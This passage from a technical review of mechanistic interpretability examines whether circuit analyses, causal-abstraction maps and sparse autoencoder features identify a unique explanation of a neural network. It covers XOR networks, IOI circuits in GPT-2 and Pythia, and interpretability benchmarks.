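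The deletion test is a more serious weakness. A circuit that still computes XOR after the rest of the network is deleted is sufficient, but the intact network may also depend on the deleted parts. The algorithm-first search avoids this problem because it patches the complete network, and its counts are far lower. In the second XOR network, the 56 candidate formulas together produced only 12 perfect mappings.

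Near-duplicates inflate both counts. The 24 listed interpretations fall into six groups of four. Within a group, the interpretations give each unit the same value on every input and differ only in which gates they assign to the units. For example, the second unit of layer 2 is an OR gate in interpretation 1 but copies the first unit of layer 1 in interpretation 3. The two gates give different results only if the first unit of layer 1 is 0 while the second is 1, and no input produces that combination. An experimenter could force it by intervening, but the result would describe a state the network never enters by itself.

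The six groups differ in where they divide the activations. The published dividing points imply that each of the circuit's four hidden units has three activation levels, one for each possible number of 1s in the input. A logic gate has only two values, so a binary interpretation must merge two of the levels, and interpretations 1 and 21 merge different ones. If three-valued features were allowed, one description of each unit would cover all 24 interpretations. Much of the disagreement in the table above therefore comes from the decision to explain the network with logic gates.

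Something similar happens in the algorithm-first search. Only four formulas had perfect mappings, and they form two pairs of logical equivalents. "Not both, and at least one" is the same condition as "neither both nor none", and the paired mappings use the same units with 0 and 1 exchanged. Méloux and colleagues meant to exclude trivial variations like this. Counting each pair of mappings once leaves six, which differ in substance because they assign the same signals to different units. The tests therefore don't identify a single explanation, but for this network the number of substantially different candidates is closer to six than to the 114,230 interpretations that the circuit-first search produced.

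### Whether there has to be only one

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. On a pragmatic view, researchers can accept several explanations as long as each lets them predict and control the network's behavior. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. On a strict view, the criteria have to become more demanding. An explanation might have to account for all of the network's states, and researchers might have to show that the parts they left out have no causal role. A third option is to require several kinds of evidence instead of a high score on one test.

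They think that clarifying the goal of the explanation resolves the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. On their view, a DAS direction that predicts and controls the output meets the pragmatic goal, whether or not the model normally uses it. But this doesn't fully settle the dispute, because practical goals differ. The direction in layer 8 is useful to someone who wants to change GPT-2's answer, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which layers the model needs for the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favors the pragmatic view, but warns that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new data. The XOR networks cannot show this divergence because, apart from noise, they have only four inputs.

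### Any algorithm in any network

The algorithm-first search looked only at sets of units, and DAS looks only at linear combinations of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between network and algorithm can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

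- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that recodes the activations so that each new coordinate alone identifies the entire state, which is possible because no layer loses information. Any variable of the algorithm can then be read from its assigned coordinate. Swapping coordinates between inputs creates combinations that never occur naturally. The map's inverse sends each of these to an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's output, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation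 exists. The map is in effect a lookup table that already contains the algorithm, so a perfect IIA is not evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

An existence proof doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map, so they also trained flexible non-linear maps. In one task, a network must judge whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation, either equal or unequal within each pair. IIA exceeded 80% on networks with random weights. They also tested a simple algorithm for the IOI task on Pythia language models, and IIA reached 100% on untrained models of every size. These experiments go beyond the theorem, since the untrained networks cannot do the task. However, one algorithm for the vector task stayed near 50% with every map they tried, and they attribute this to the maps having too little capacity.

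When the test sentences contained only new names, the untrained 410-million-parameter model no longer matched the algorithm, while the trained one still matched perfectly, so the test exposed the false explanation. But testing on new inputs may not be enough to choose between two algorithms in a network that can do the task. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to compute a logical function using one of two algorithms, so they knew the right answer. With linear maps, the built-in algorithm scored about 100% from the second layer on, and its rival scored about 75% in one case and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% on fresh inputs.

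Linear maps gave the right answer here, but that justifies using them elsewhere only if other networks also represent their variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps can connect causally unrelated features and imitate the proposed variable, for example by making a subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural.

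Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that if "implementing" a computation is defined loosely, it is trivial to say that a system implements one. Geiger and colleagues accept that if any map is allowed, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, but they argue that few of these algorithms explain anything. On their view, a good explanation also predicts what happens with new inputs or after further training. For instance, a child who compares shapes and faces by a general rule for sameness should be able to compare arrows too. Which maps to allow then depends on what the researcher wants to predict. This position is reasonable, and the test with new names supports it, but it gives up the idea that the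 network alone determines its explanation.

### Identifying a class of explanations

If many explanations are valid, the thing to identify may be a class of equivalent ones. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if the same networks implement both. Let $\Pi^{-1}(A)$ be the set of implementations of interpretation $A$, given a permitted class of maps $\Pi$. The distance between two interpretations is

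$$d(A_1,A_2)=d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\,\Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big)$$

where $d_H$, the Hausdorff distance, is the farthest that any member of one set lies from the nearest member of the other. Interpretations count as approximately equivalent when this distance is small.

Researchers cannot list all implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then measure how often two variants of the same model have more similar activations than variants of two different models. If the models share an interpretation, this should happen about half the time, giving an equivalence score close to 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

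The researchers tested the method on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of models with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia, the averages were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

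This could remove near-duplicates in a principled way, but the earlier problems remain. A researcher has to know which components lie outside the circuit to make the variants, and if a model has many valid circuits, the choice of circuit may affect the score. The definition also depends on which maps are permitted. Sun and Toneva cite Sutter and colleagues' theorem to show that with no restriction on the maps, the set of implementations becomes too large to be informative. Their experiments compare different models, not rival explanations of one model, so they don't show how many classes the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network would form.

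## Tests on language models, learned features and benchmark answer keys (2025–2026)

In language models, researchers look for rival explanations by repeating a search and comparing the results. When searching for circuits, they usually treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges.

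Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched this graph for circuits that pick the unrepeated name in the IOI task. They used gradient descent to select edges, set all other edges to zero, and added a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit they already had. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, scored the right name higher every time. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

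The test is easy to pass, because a circuit only has to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues also used a second search method, Edge Pruning, with two different goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to do the task, and by 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. A stricter criterion therefore removes some of the variation between circuits, but far from all of it.

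Their smallest circuit has three edges and is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head in layer 10 to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the probability of names it attends to. Nothing in the three-edge circuit directs the head's attention, so it probably attends about equally to every token and suppresses the repeated name twice, which would be enough to favor the other name. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, which is not how the intact model seems to do it.

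### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and should then repeat the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. Word lengths were matched, so the conditions differed mainly in how rare the words were.

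The researchers used ACDC, an algorithm that removes an edge if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output. They ran it three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Overlap in the table is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either one.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
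|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, and the gap was statistically reliable in every model. But repeating the search within one band changed the circuit far more than changing the band did. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three runs. The circuits still worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

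The circuits shared a common core only under a majority rule. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. Edges found in all five recovered much less, from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that "band-specific" edges are 81% to 97% as helpful on other bands as on their own. This evidence is weaker than it appears because, in every model, the gain they attribute to these edges equals the whole gap between the strict core and the complete circuit. The edges they added therefore seem to include many that several bands share, which makes the figure another measure of how well whole circuits transfer.

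The averages also obscure an asymmetry in the 1.4B model, where circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, since rare words gave larger circuits. A patching test on the complete model supports their main conclusion without relying on the circuits. They swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the new activation at least 94% of the time, as it did for swaps within a band.

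As a positive control, to check that their method could detect a difference in mechanism if one existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signaled that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another that it should answer from a memorized table. In six of the networks, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying and disabling MLP layers damaged only the memorized answers, so the two rules clearly used different parts. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Same-rule circuits also transferred almost perfectly, while the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, though real models may contain subtler differences.

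They repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement and got similar results, except that rare words no longer gave larger circuits and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

Many researchers run a circuit with every outgoing connection of its components, including connections the search rejected. This looser practice raised the accuracy of the 1.4B model's strict core from about 12% to 97%, so it can make a nearly useless set of edges look like a complete explanation.

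Bayat Makou and colleagues show that the search is unstable and that several small circuits can pass the same tests. They caution that this variety doesn't establish that the model contains several independent mechanisms.

### Changing the analysis instead of the inputs

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The question was a practical one. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work, and such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write a contradictory one. Mahale varied seven choices in a search for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small:

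- the objective of the search
- what replaces a removed activation
- how prompts are corrupted
- the measure of success
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which here selects the prompts

Every option came from published software. One search objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit.

The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behavior arises and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The statements placed the behavior in early layers for about 48% of circuits and in late layers for 44%. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement,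 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. Given how accurate they were, chance alone would produce about 59.7%, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not different samples of one mechanism.

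The results conflict partly because the circuits differ in quality. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits kept at least 80% of the original model's accuracy, except in the smallest model. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten edges, and accuracy at the low end is about 51%, no better than guessing between two names. Circuits this inaccurate fail to explain the model's behavior, so they don't count as competing explanations of it.

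This can't be the whole answer, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits that were 95% accurate. But the copying circuits might not have had much higher kappas. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, and circuits with the same average accuracies would agree on about 79% to 92% if they made their mistakes independently. Accurate circuits make few mistakes, and those mistakes may depend on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing edges. So circuits with a low kappa can still share a mechanism, and high raw agreement is poor evidence that they do. The copying study's better evidence for a shared mechanism is its patching test on the complete model.

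Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and used one main procedure. Mahale instead changed the procedure, and found that the choice of replacement activations, in combination with the corrupted prompts, accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a circuit reflects the analyst's settings more than the rarity of the words. Mahale's study covers only one model and one task, so it is unclear how large the effect is elsewhere.

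In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reduce one source of instability, the choice of examples. They rerun a circuit search on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that it selects almost every time. They prove, at a chosen level of confidence, that small edits to the dataset cannot change these decisions. For example, if each run drops 90% of the examples and a component must appear in more than 95% of runs, the guarantee covers up to five additions, deletions or substitutions. On language tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges with the same or higher accuracy. But the guarantee applies to one search procedure, and a different procedure could produce a different circuit that is equally stable.

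### Several sets of neurons, or several networks

Chen and colleagues found separate circuits by searching a whole model, whereas *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of just 12 neurons per question. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, the experimenter chose 12 influential neurons and, for each of their 4,096 subsets, replaced the activations of the neurons in that subset with those from the first step alone. Non-overlapping subsets could each make the model prefer the intermediate answer in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. These counts exclude questions where replacing the activations of all 12 neurons did not make the model prefer the intermediate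 answer.

This shows that no particular neuron in those groups was necessary, but it doesn't show that each subset is a separate mechanism. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, so two halves of one distributed signal could each be strong enough to change the answer.

Networks trained from different random seeds need different numbers of components, which is a separate finding from the one above. *Same behavior, different mechanism* compares the original GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ only in their seeds. In the IOI task, the original needed three attention heads for patching to succeed more than 90% of the time, while each of the five needed two. In each of those five models, only one of all possible pairs of heads was sufficient, so by this test each has a single smallest circuit. Working with whole heads and a high threshold leaves far fewer candidates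 than selecting among thousands of edges.

### Whether autoencoders find the same features

If heads and neurons are poor units, a circuit might be better defined over learned features. Sparse autoencoders can learn such features, but the same problem arises for the features themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, with different random starting weights.

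An autoencoder's features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used a standard matching algorithm to pair each feature with one in the other dictionary. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back. They counted a feature as shared only if both directions gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an MLP layer of Pythia-160M and dictionaries of 32,768 features, 42% were shared. For Llama 3 8B and dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

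Many unshared features had good descriptions, although shared features were easier to describe on average. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. As with the random directions in BERT, a good description is no evidence that the model uses the feature.

Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Older autoencoder designs, which penalize total feature activity, were more consistent than TopK autoencoders, which allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

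Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that TopK autoencoders can achieve high consistency. They match the decoder directions of two dictionaries and average the absolute cosine similarities, which gives a score of 0.80 on language-model activations. This score is an average similarity, so it does not mean that 80% of features match. In principle, the average could be 0.80 with only a third of the features above 0.7, if that third matched perfectly and the rest were just below it. The real share above 0.7 is probably higher, since Paulo and Belrose found that most pairs were either very similar or quite dissimilar.

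Song and colleagues also argue that, in theory, enough varied data can determine a dictionary uniquely, except for the order and scale of its directions. This requires that every activation be an exact sum of at most $k$ directions from the dictionary, and that no two such sums with different coefficients coincide. They tested this by planting 16 random directions in an eight-dimensional space and generating data from three at a time. A TopK autoencoder recovered the planted directions with a score of 0.97, while a standard one scored 0.63. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions would also score about 0.6 in so small a space, so the standard autoencoder did little better than chance.

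The theorem offers little assurance about language models. It requires perfect reconstruction, and the number of data points in its guarantee is

$$n=k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

where $d$ is the number of features. This is about 940,000 for the toy example, which worked with only 50,000. For 32,768 features with 32 active at a time, it exceeds $10^{200}$. The experiments on real activations are therefore better evidence than the theorem that consistency can be improved.

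But consistent features could still be the wrong ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a canonical set of features as unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Many of these features improved the reconstruction, which showed that they carried information the smaller dictionaries lacked and that the smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete.

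Larger dictionaries had a different fault, which was that they could merge separate concepts into one feature. If data has three colors and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, one for each color and shape, and needs two to describe a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and needs only one. Because training rewards using few active features, it favors the nine combinations even if the network represents color and shape separately. Leask and colleagues found real cases by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. A feature for "Einstein", for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

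So two large autoencoders could agree perfectly on the nine combinations and both miss the six simpler features. Song and colleagues reasonably treat consistency as a prerequisite for canonical features, but consistency cannot show which dictionary size is right. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### What benchmarks treat as the answer

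The oldest standard for benchmarking circuit-finding methods is a circuit that people found by hand, usually the one for the IOI task. A method scores well if it recovers the same components. The two circuits that Chen and colleagues found show the problem with this standard, because both perform the task perfectly but no reference could closely match both. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the hand-found circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

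Other benchmarks use transformers built or trained to contain a known mechanism. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench, from Rohan Gupta and colleagues in 2024, consists of transformers trained to follow a chosen circuit, with a penalty when components outside it affect the output. Both methods guarantee that at least one correct explanation exists and that its location is known. The InterpBench penalty also helps rule out rival mechanisms, because a component that has no effect on the output cannot belong to one.

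Neither approach guarantees that only the planted explanation passes a given test. If the planted circuit contains redundant connections, a method can omit some of them and still reproduce the behavior. A different algorithm may also fit the same components, as Sutter and colleagues found when they allowed non-linear maps. In the copying study's positive control, the researchers had verified which components each rule used, but repeated searches for the same rule still found circuits whose edges overlapped by only 0.79 and that worked equally well. A benchmark that counted matching edges would score some of those circuits below others despite their equal performance.

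The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, can score circuits without an answer key by measuring how well they preserve the model's performance with few components. Chen and colleagues object that this method also assumes a single minimal mechanism. Their objection seems too strong, since two different circuits of equal size and performance can receive the same score. The greater risk is that a compact circuit succeeds by a shortcut. A score based only on accuracy and size would rate the three-edge IOI circuit very highly, whether or not the model normally counts names.

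Rankings may also depend on the task and on how researchers run the circuits. A version of EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, has the best average score on MIB. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits matched for size on the copying task, keeping only the selected edges. EAP-IG recovered 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79% to 99%.
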